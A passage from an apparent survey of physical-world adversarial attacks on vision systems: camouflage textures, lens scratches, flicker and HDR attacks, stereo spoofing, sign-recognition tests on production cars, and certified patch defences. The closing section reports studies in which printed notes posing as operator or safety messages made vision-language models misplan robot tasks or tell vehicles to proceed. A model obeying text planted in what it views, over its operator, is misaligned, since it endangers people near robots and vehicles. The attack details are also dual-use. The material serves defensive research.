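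In simulation, adding insulating squares made the attack more successful up to 36 squares and slightly less successful beyond that. A fully insulated garment in the group's earlier work had only a weak effect. These results suggest that the detector responds more to the arrangement of warm and cold areas than to the total heat. The coat also works less well in weather above about 30 °C, when the squares are nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades.

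### Car surfaces and transfer across many models

A texture that covers a whole car has to work from every side, but the camera sees only part of it at a time. Liu and colleagues optimised one in the driving simulator CARLA, using the differentiable renderer described earlier. The views covered four kinds of daylight, distances from 5 to 40 metres and every direction around the car. At each step, they updated only the visible parts of the texture, because the smoothness penalty would otherwise have blurred the pattern on the hidden sides. They also blanked out random blocks of the texture to stop the attack from relying on a few small areas. Without this blanking, the success rate fell by 6 to 7 percentage points.

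The main aim was transfer. The team compared existing vehicle textures and found that those computed on a single detector worked much less well on detectors of a different design. An attacker can optimise on several surrogates at once, but surrogates that are too similar add little. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the gradients that two detectors, $a$ and $b$, give for the same picture:

$$S(a, b) = \frac{\langle g_a, g_b \rangle}{\lVert g_a \rVert_2\, \lVert g_b \rVert_2}$$

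The similarity between two detectors is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. It is 1 if both gradients would change the texture in the same way and −1 if they would change it in opposite ways. Starting with the least similar pair, the program kept adding the detector least like those already chosen. The final set of surrogates contained YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. Adding a fifth hardly improved the attack.

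Surrogates that differ this much often have conflicting gradients. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for one detector and (−1.6, 1.2) for another. Their sum is (−0.6, 1.2), and a step in that direction weakens the attack on the first detector, because the second gradient is longer. Liu and colleagues first transform the gradients to be perpendicular and equally long, changing them as evenly as possible. In this example, the sum of the transformed gradients improves the attack on both detectors. They do this separately for each block of 16 by 16 texture pixels, since the gradients may conflict on the doors but not on the roof.

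Another part of the loss reduces the strength and variation of the detectors' internal features over the car, on the assumption that different networks extract similar features even if they turn them into boxes differently. The table gives the percentage of views in which the detector's confidence fell below 50%. The last two columns cover detectors that the attack did not use.

| Texture | Four surrogates | Other convolutional networks | Other vision transformers |
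|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, simulated | 76.81 | 82.08 | 79.99 |
| No feature loss, simulated | 57.91 | 68.75 | 64.93 |
| No smoothness penalty, simulated | 63.67 | 67.90 | 66.45 |
| Full method, on a 1:18 model car | 65.71 | 72.76 | 70.63 |

The attack worked better on unfamiliar detectors than on the surrogate models used to develop it, perhaps because the selection favoured unusual models. Smoothness improved the attack by 13 to 14 percentage points, a benefit that the 2016 eyeglass experiments had not measured, but this result comes only from simulation. The attack was about 10 points weaker when the texture was printed, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. Testing on a model car also leaves out some of the difficulties of using a full-size vehicle on a road.

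Earlier vehicle textures were least effective when the simulated camera viewed the car from the side at a low angle, where more of the visible surface is uncovered. The new texture also weakened from this view, but less.

### The car wrap of August 2026

Uncovered surfaces also mattered in a widely reported attempt to hide a real car from a commercial camera. At the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a patterned vinyl wrap past a Flock camera. Flock's cameras read licence plates and record a vehicle's make, colour and other visible features. Swearingen told reporters that the test proved that the pattern worked.

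According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), the wrap is supposed to stop software from recognising a vehicle in camera footage, though the camera still records it. Swearingen's program, noRecognition, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It generates a pattern, tests it against detection software and adjusts it if the software still detects the object, so it does not need the detector's gradients. By his account, after about 31 million tests it produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. noRecognition is also a clothing brand that sells crowdfunded garments (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

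Some early coverage treated the demonstration as settled. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, wrote that the patterns can prevent detection. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) was more cautious, noting that the demonstration was a single test and that no video was available yet.

Donut Media's video, which came out around the start of September, showed a more mixed result. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the team tested the car in three states:

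| State of the car | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected, with over 90% confidence |
| Body wrapped | Still detected, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
| Body and windows wrapped | The camera did not trigger |

The bare car is a useful control because it shows that the camera was working. But covering the windows hides one of the features that make a car recognizable. To isolate the pattern's effect, testers would need to cover the same surfaces with a plain wrap, like the size-matched controls in the tests of aerial decals. Carscoops describes no such trial and gives no number of passes or success rate by distance, angle or light. The video shows that a commercial camera can fail to register a heavily covered car, but not how often it fails or how much the pattern contributes. Covering the side windows also blocks the driver's view, which makes the method impractical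 on the road.

### A defence that comes with a proof

A detector that resists every known patch may still fail against a better one. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no patch within stated limits can change the answer. *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), does this for image classifiers by covering parts of the picture. It needs a set of square masks arranged so that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is. The program then works in two rounds:

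1. It covers the picture with each mask in turn and classifies every result. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, leaves it in place and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all these doubly masked pictures get the same label as the first mask alone gave, it returns that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

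The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs of identical masks. In the first round, one mask covers the patch, which leaves the same image as the clean picture under that mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. If all the first-round labels agree, they must therefore be correct.

If the first-round labels disagree, some may be wrong because their masks left the patch visible. In the second round, the program also adds the mask that hides the patch, which makes the label correct. The results then no longer match, so the wrong label fails the test and cannot replace a correct majority label. If the majority label is wrong, the mask that hides the patch is in the minority, and its label passes because it stays correct under every second mask.

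The masks have to be larger than the patch because the patch's location is unknown. If the masks are $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each mask must be $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a square patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, 36 in all, the positions are up to 33 pixels apart, so each mask must be 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the picture. To meet the condition, the classifier has to recognise the object with any two of these squares missing. For a patch covering 20% of the picture, the masks must be 120 pixels wide, and two of them can hide more than half of the picture.

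With a patch covering 2% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. Checking this requires the clean picture and its true label, so in use, an operator can't tell whether the guarantee covers a particular picture.

The basic proof also assumes a single patch. With two patches in unknown places, the program has to hide both at once, so each mask in its set becomes a pair of squares. The classifier then has to be right with up to four squares hidden. With 36 possible positions for each square, the number of combinations to check for each picture rises from 666 to 66,711.

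PatchCleanser returns one label for a whole picture, so it does not protect a detector. *ObjectSeeker*, by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), adapts the idea to patches that hide objects from detectors. It blanks out everything on one side of a line, runs the detector on the rest, repeats this for many lines and merges the boxes it finds. This works only if at least one of the blanked-out areas covers the patch and leaves enough of the object in view. Neither method's guarantee applies to the thermal coat or the vehicle textures of 2026, because a mask that covered the whole pattern would also cover most of the person or car.

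## Attacks through light, lenses and exposure

Patches, clothing and car wraps change an object's surface. An attacker can instead change the light that falls on the object, the lens in front of the camera, or the light that reaches the sensor during an exposure. These attacks give even less control over individual pixels than a printed patch does, because optics and timing restrict the shapes a perturbation can take.

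### Light cast on the scene

The light that a surface sends towards a camera is roughly

$$I = r\,(E + P)$$

where $r$ is the share of light the surface reflects, $E$ is the light already falling on it and $P$ is the light an attacker adds with a projector. Suppose the projector adds 500 lux, about the level of office lighting. On a sign in a dim room at 250 lux, the lit parts become three times as bright. In daylight at 50,000 lux, they become 1% brighter. Projected patterns are therefore mainly a threat indoors and after dark. They can be very effective there, as the projected patches in the 2025 end-to-end study were.

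An attacker can darken part of a surface by blocking the sun with an object, which a projector can't do. The attacker chooses the shadow's outline and position but has almost no control over its colours. The outline blurs by about a centimetre for every metre between the object and the surface, and it drifts as the sun moves. A mirror instead throws a bright patch of sunlight onto the surface, which can nearly double the brightness of a sign even at midday. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* lists engineered shadows and reflections among the known attacks on vision systems. Both also occur naturally, so passers-by have little reason to suspect them.

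A defender can weaken projections and shadows by adding light, because a larger $E$ reduces the attacker's share of the total. This doesn't help much against a laser aimed at the camera. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a real-time defence for vehicles against lasers that create misleading patterns in camera images. According to the paper, earlier laser attacks were hard to use in real time because they needed constant adjustment.

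### Dots and scratches on the lens

A small dot on a lens is far too close to be in focus, so it appears in the picture as a large, translucent blur. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, used such dots to make a classifier misread every object of one type that the camera sees. They model a dot of colour $\gamma$ as a blend with the original pixel $x(i,j)$:

$$x'(i,j) = \big(1-\alpha(i,j)\big)\,x(i,j) + \alpha(i,j)\,\gamma$$

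The opacity $\alpha$ is highest at the centre of the dot and falls towards its edge. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a dark dot with a value of 0.1 changes a bright pixel from 0.9 to 0.66 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

This formula allows many dots that are impossible to print, so Li and colleagues started with real ones. They printed 50 dots on transparent film, photographed a scene with and without each dot, and fitted the formula to the pairs of pictures. This fixed the size, opacity and softness of the dots. The attack could use up to ten dots, each in any position and in one of ten colours. It therefore had about 30 numbers to choose, far fewer than a digital attack has. The program tried every position and colour for one dot at a time, kept the best, and then adjusted the positions using gradients.

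A printed sticker on a real camera made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label 52% of the time, averaged over five pairs of object and target label (the paper's abstract gives 49.6%). The classifier's accuracy fell to 27%. In a simulated test on ImageNet pictures of street signs, accuracy fell from 64% to 18%, and the classifier gave the chosen label 33% of the time, averaged over 50 random targets. The attacker had full access to the classifier.

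Li and colleagues say the blurs are almost unnoticeable to anyone who doesn't know what to look for. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* disputes this, because the same marks appear in every frame and anyone who inspects the lens will find the sticker. Its own attack uses scratches, which look like ordinary wear. A scratch has little effect until a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines through it. The scratch then scatters some of the light into a long streak across the picture, close to the light source.

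The attack targets models that estimate distance from a single picture. One picture doesn't determine distance, so these models rely on learned cues such as outlines, shading and the point where an object meets the ground. A streak across a car can disturb all of these cues. The attacker optimises the angle and position of two scratches, using only the model's outputs. The table shows the simulated change in a vehicle's estimated distance at night, as a percentage of its true distance.

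| Depth model | Random scratches | Optimised to look closer | Optimised to look farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

The optimised scratches had a clearly larger effect than random damage, though for MonoDepth2 and DCPI-Depth the difference was only slight in one direction. An attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which vehicles will appear in front of the camera. On new scenes with vehicles at similar distances and angles, the scratches kept 24% to 92% of their effect. 3D object detectors were less sensitive, with changes of at most 8.5%.

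For the road test, the researchers mounted a camera with a scratched cover next to one with a clean cover and drove a car towards them. The effect was largest when the car was about 20 metres away. In the strongest case, md4all estimated the distance as 26 metres through the scratched cover and 20 through the clean one. At night with the car's lights off, the scratched cover changed the average estimates by less than 2%, so the streak caused the error rather than the scratched cover alone.

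None of the three software defences solved the problem. Removing flare from the picture reduced the error but risked deleting real detail, and general image enhancement sometimes increased it. Adversarial training failed once the attacker optimised new scratches against the retrained model. Inspecting the lens is probably more reliable than any of these defences.

### Flicker and the rolling shutter

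Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another. If row $k$ starts $k\tau$ seconds after the first row and each exposure lasts $T$ seconds, the row records

$$B_k = \int_{k\tau}^{k\tau+T} L(t)\,dt$$

where $L(t)$ is the brightness of the light at time $t$. If the light is steady, every row receives the same amount. If it flickers, some rows collect more light than others, and the picture shows horizontal stripes.

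Ordinary lamps can cause bands in a picture. Suppose a lamp on a 50 Hz mains supply brightens and dims 100 times a second, and the camera takes 20 milliseconds to go through all its rows. The lamp completes two cycles in that time, so the picture contains two bright and two dark bands. People in the room see no flicker, because the eye perceives a steady light of average brightness above roughly 50 to 90 cycles a second.

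An attacker can choose the stripes by controlling the flicker. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) cites such attacks that add misleading stripes, make objects disappear from a model's output or fake traffic-light signals. The stripes always follow the rows, so the attacker has much less freedom than with a patch.

An exposure of 10 milliseconds covers one full cycle of the lamp in the example, so every row collects the same light and the stripes vanish. Cameras use this method against mains flicker, but it requires knowing the frequency, and bright scenes need shorter exposures. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, which removes the stripes, so flicker can only make whole frames brighter or darker.

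### Cameras that merge several exposures

A single exposure often can't capture both a bright sky and a dark doorway. Many cameras therefore take several pictures in quick succession, with short exposures for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merge them. This is called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, and it assumes that the light stays the same throughout.

Domeke and colleagues aimed a pulsed lamp at a camera so that its short and long exposures implied different brightnesses for the same scene. Suppose a point in the scene sends 2 units of light per millisecond. A 1-millisecond exposure records 2 units and an 8-millisecond exposure records 16, so both imply a brightness of 2. If a flash adds 24 units during the long exposure only, that exposure records 40 units and implies a brightness of 5, and the software has to merge conflicting measurements. The researchers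 did not need access to the camera or exact synchronisation with it.

They tested seven cameras in low light, with the lamp 2 metres away. The controls were a steady light of matching brightness and a lamp flashing at random frequencies. The table shows the percentage of frames that were darker than each control by at least the stated amount.

| Camera | 50% darker than steady light | 80% darker than steady light | 50% darker than random flashes | 80% darker than random flashes |
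|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.1 | 24.9 |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7 | 33.7 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0 | 0 | 19.7 | 8.0 |
| Three other cameras | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, no merging | 27.0 | 1.0 | 30.3 | 6.3 |

The camera in the last row weakens the explanation because it does not merge exposures, yet more than a quarter of its frames lost half their brightness. Pulsed light must therefore also disturb cameras in other ways. Merging remains a plausible cause of the extreme darkening in the first two cameras, but one control camera isn't enough to prove it. Manufacturers keep their merging software secret, so Domeke and colleagues could not check which step failed.

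The Wyze security camera gives the clearest sign that timing matters. It switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the twenty trials with the two controls. It evidently treated the scene as too dark, even though a bright lamp was shining at it.

In simulation, the attack's effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime it changed brightness by less than about 8% even at close range. Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device, in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres straight ahead. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. Some of the footage contained a dark horizontal band, which a rolling shutter could also produce.

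The proposed defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards one that disagrees with the rest. In simulation, it detected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases without rejecting any clean ones, and it cut the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. This was an easy test, because the corruption always affected only the longest of three exposures. The prototype took 109 milliseconds per picture, which is too slow for video at 30 frames a second. Sensors that capture bright and dark detail simultaneously avoid the timing gap.

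### Stereo cameras and repeated patterns

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly shifts. The shift, called disparity, is

$$d = \frac{fb}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ is the distance between the cameras and $Z$ is the distance to the object. To find the disparity, software compares a small area in the left picture with candidates along the same row in the right picture and picks the best match. Xing and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this as choosing the $d$ with the lowest matching cost $C(x,d)$ for each pixel $x$. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

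$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for any whole number $n$, so several matches look equally good. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, a striped surface 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 fit just as well, and these correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, all of which had this weakness. In one test, a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement gives no error sizes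 or success rates. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

Repeating a pattern does not always fool a stereo depth model. When Xing and colleagues repeated a pattern inside a small patch 7 metres away, the model estimated 7.1 metres, probably because the surroundings helped it find the right match. They then optimised the structure of the pattern, and the resulting patches fooled two leading stereo models and a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) identifies repeated blocks, dense hollow shapes and a lack of blur as the three features that disrupt depth estimates most.

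False matches can also come from glare. In *DoubleStar* (2021), an attacker shines two lights at a stereo camera, and each light produces a glare spot in both pictures. If the software matches one light's spot in the left picture with the other light's spot in the right, it reports an obstacle at the wrong distance. Depending on the arrangement, the false obstacle can be nearer or farther than the lights. A scratch on just one lens can also cause a large error. In a test for *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a commercial stereo camera measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away.

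Rampazzi's team changed the matching software instead of training models on more striped pictures. The new version of the conventional algorithms detects repetition and avoids wrong matches. The team altered the AI models so that they respond differently to repeated patterns.

### What people see and what cameras record

Silicon camera sensors detect near-infrared light, which people can't see. Colour cameras usually have a filter to block it, but many security cameras remove the filter at night. Without the filter, an infrared pattern on a sign can be bright in the picture but invisible to a driver.

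A projected picture hardly affects a thermal camera, but warming part of a surface can change its thermal image without changing its colour. The insulated coat used the same difference between thermal and visible images. Systems that combine two kinds of sensor can still be attacked. In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) used an inexpensive optical filter to show one scene to a colour camera and another to an infrared depth sensor.

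These differences make it harder to measure how visible an attack is. In a digital attack, the person and the model receive the same file, so comparing the original file with the altered one covers both. In a rolling-shutter attack, the stripes may have a huge Lp norm, although someone standing next to the camera sees only a steady lamp. Conversely, the median brightness of the Wyze camera's picture fell only from 11.2 to 9.0 under attack, but anyone nearby would have seen a bright lamp pointing at the camera.

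However well a distance between two recorded images matches human vision, it describes only what someone watching the footage would notice. To find out what a bystander would notice, researchers have to compare the scene itself with and without the attack.

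## From a misread frame to a misled vehicle or robot

Most of the success rates so far are percentages of photographs or video frames, but a vehicle does not act on each frame separately. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, a car covers the last 30 metres before a stop sign in about 2.2 seconds. A camera that records 20 frames a second photographs the sign about 45 times in that distance. An attack that fools the detector in 80% of those frames still leaves nine in which the detector finds the sign.

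The effect of those nine frames depends on the rest of the software. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next and typically keeps an object for up to three seconds after the detector loses it. A map may already list the sign. Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser pulses, can detect an obstacle that the camera misses, although they help much less with the printing on a sign. The planner then picks a speed and a path, and it may brake for crossing traffic even if the detector misses the stop sign. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how perception errors spread and grow on their way to reasoning, planning and action. The same stages can also offset an error, and a frame-level success rate does not show whether the error will grow or be offset.

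### Three published attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on whole cars. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, which they kept anonymous, and tried to stop them from detecting road signs. They chose three attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues) and the later SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them. In the original papers' settings, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5% to 98.7% of the time, at least about as often as the originals.

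The team computed each of the three attacks on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gives five pairings of car and sign. Across all attacks and surrogates, that makes 30 combinations.

They set up the printed signs on an empty rooftop car park, started about 50 metres away and drove past at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The table shows how many runs were successful attacks.

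| Attack and surrogate | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, or 51.6% on average. These rates also did not predict which attacks would do better here. FTE had the highest rate and had previously fooled an unidentified commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest rate and produced one of the two successes. The averages are not strictly comparable,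 because the earlier rates are mostly per frame and the new one is per drive.

Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination precisely. By the formula used earlier for the aerial decals, three failures in three independent runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues could not add many more runs without the daylight changing. All the tests were run on sunny afternoons, so they do not cover night, rain or glare.

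The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, but the team tested one model from each of four brands. A maker's other models may use different cameras or software, so the real share is probably smaller. Maps probably don't explain the failures, because no map could have listed signs the team had just put up on a roof.

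### Cars that remember a sign

While looking for the reason, the team found that some of the cars store a sign's type and position after detecting it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had stood. In every trial, cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there. They cleared the stored sign only after passing the spot, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. Car 1 showed no evidence of it.

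With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose there are $k$ such moments, and at moment $i$ a hiding attack works with probability $h_i$ and a fake sign with probability $a_i$. If the moments are independent, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} h_i, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - a_i)$$

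An attack that must hide the sign at all ten moments, and does so 90% of the time at each, succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A fake sign that has to work at only one of the ten, and does so 10% of the time at each, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The print, the weather and the detector stay the same during one approach, so an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next. Suppose the attack hides the sign at every moment on half of all drives, when the light suits it, and at 80% of moments on the other half. The average is still 90%, but the sign now stays hidden throughout on (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 55%, of drives. If all ten moments always succeeded or failed together, hiding would succeed on 90% of drives and the fake sign on 10%, the same as their rates at a single moment. Figures that assume independent moments therefore overstate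 the effect of memory whenever the moments tend to succeed or fail together.

An attacker does worse when the attack's success rate varies during a drive. An attack that always works at nine moments and always fails at the tenth also averages 90%, but it never hides the sign from a car that stores its detections, because the car detects the sign at the tenth moment. The published attacks have weak stretches like this. Wang and colleagues printed all three and tested each outdoors on a stop sign, against a detector the attacker had full access to. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each attack hid the sign.

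| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Estimate for a car with memory | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

To get the last row, they divided the approach into $n$ equal stretches with success rates $f_1$ to $f_n$ and calculated

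$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the minimum time the car must detect a sign to store it in memory. The car has $d/(vt)$ separate chances to detect the sign as it approaches, and the exponent divides them equally among the stretches.

The result depends heavily on $t$, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car test showed only that one second is enough. At 30 mph over 30 metres, the car gets about two chances to detect the sign if $t$ is one second and about 45 if $t$ is 0.05 seconds. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames at every distance would succeed on 79% of approaches in the first case and on fewer than 1% in the second. The team averaged over this whole range of $t$ and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph, so the estimates in the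 table are rough. By the same formula, a car at 5 mph has six times as many chances as one at 30 mph, so the slow rooftop runs may have been harder for the attacker than ordinary driving would be.

Memory can't explain the whole result on the production cars. Car 1 had no memory, yet every attack on it failed, while car 2 had memory and was the only car that any attack fooled. The attacks' poor transfer to other detectors is a simpler explanation for much of their failure. On six research detectors other than the surrogates, the three attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average. That rate falls to an estimated 12.6% for a car with memory.

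The team did not test fake signs on the cars, so the advantage of fake signs rests on the calculation. SIB has both a hiding and an appearing version. With full access to the detector, the frame-level success rate is about three times as high for hiding as for appearing. But with memory included, the estimates are 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing, and on unfamiliar detectors they are 12.4% and 64.2%. A defender needs only one correct detection to defeat a hiding attack, but a defence against fake signs has to work at every moment.

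### Where in a scene a patch works

Weak stretches depend on the scene as well as the attack. Yuan and Zhang used 3D reconstructions to test how changes of viewpoint affect patches. They call the set of conditions under which a fixed patch works its operational envelope. Their seven real scenes contained objects such as a stop sign, a laptop and a binder. The table shows how often, in per cent, a printed patch made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label.

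| Distance | 0–15° off centre | 15–45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57 | 30.22 | 0.19 |
| 1–3 m | 60.71 | 48.96 | 66.89 |
| Over 3 m | 24.70 | 20.24 | – |

Few of these cells have a rate close to the overall figure of about 45%. Angle alone can't explain the pattern, since steep views stopped the patch from working at close range but not between one and three metres. The cells may contain different mixtures of scenes, which would make their rates hard to compare.

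For a larger test, Yuan and Zhang used 59 reconstructed scenes from CO3D, a collection of pictures taken around single objects, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving recordings. They optimised a patch for one view of each scene, then rendered 2,457 other views with the patch unchanged. They varied nine camera properties, including direction, distance and zoom. For attacks that only had to suppress the right answer, they subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch, because a detector also misses ordinary signs from difficult angles.

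The patch worked most often near the camera view used to optimise it, and less often as the camera moved away from that view. Tilting the camera sideways mattered less than most other changes, because the patch keeps nearly the same size and shape in the picture. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at steep angles and unfavourable distances. Round patches did about as well as square ones.

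In the driving scenes, the envelope of views in which the patch worked was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. Moving the camera one way brings the patch into fuller view, while moving it the other way turns the patch edge-on or pushes it out of the frame. Two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also failed at different points along the same changes of view. If a car stores the signs it detects, a patch meant to hide a sign fails when the car is outside the envelope long enough to detect and store that sign once.

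These tests still measure only the detector's output. They leave out weather, motion blur, changing light, and systems that combine a camera with radar or lidar.

### Signs that a model can read

Some robots and experimental driving systems pass the camera image to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model can read text in the image, so an attacker can place a written instruction in front of the camera. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it was only supposed to examine.

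A sticker can make a model misread a stop sign as a speed limit, whereas a written instruction can mislead a model that reads it correctly but treats it as a command from its operator. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested this with photographs of a real robot's workspace. The models had to plan how to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket while a printed note lay on the table. The team tried 20 hostile notes and a neutral one that wished the reader a nice day, with three arrangements of the objects and three wordings of the command.

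| Model | Mentions the note (%) | Obeys a note it mentions (%) | Attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 76.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1 | 56.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2 | 20.7 | 5.0 |

The neutral note never caused an error, so the content of the hostile notes caused the errors, not the presence of paper or print. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. This is limited evidence about the mechanism, because the answer format required the model to choose a basket before giving its explanation.

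Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes presented as coming from a system, an operator or a safety rule succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the command. Notes that replaced the sorting rule worked only if the operator's command had stated one. On Gemini, stating a rule in the command raised these notes' success rate from zero to 38%.

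The study ran 5,670 trials, but they came in sets of ten near-identical repeats, so each model faced only 189 different combinations of picture and command. The results cover only plans, which no robot arm carried out, and a later safety check might have stopped some of them.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed a robot in the way of a small robotic car, so that the right command was to stop, and designed signs to make the model tell the car to proceed. The attacker could query the model and knew its standing instructions, but had no access to its internals. The team printed the signs and took new pictures of them with the car's camera in different light and positions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model told the car to proceed.

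| Model | No sign | Sign on the robot ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28 | 87.76 | 92.50 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.40 | 54.29 | 42.14 |

In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the car might collide with something, but then took the sign to mean it was safe to move. The percentages are based on the model's commands, not on collisions. To test continuous control, the team simulated a drone that had to choose between two roofs. It always landed on the clear one until they put a sign on the other, which it then chose in 92% of runs.

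A sign's appearance matters as well as its words. In a set of simulated landing images, signs with optimised wording and colours fooled GPT-4o 72.75% of the time. The rate fell to 25.50% with plain colours, and to 6.30% with optimised colours but poorly chosen words. A person would read the plain and coloured versions the same way, so a readable sign can also exploit the kind of visual sensitivity that adversarial patches rely on.

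One sign can work on many models, and the attacker needs no gradients, because the message is in ordinary language. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, placed printed instructions in the path of a real ground vehicle, indoors and outdoors. The attacker knew the assistant's name but not the user's request. The attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time across the six models that steered the vehicle.

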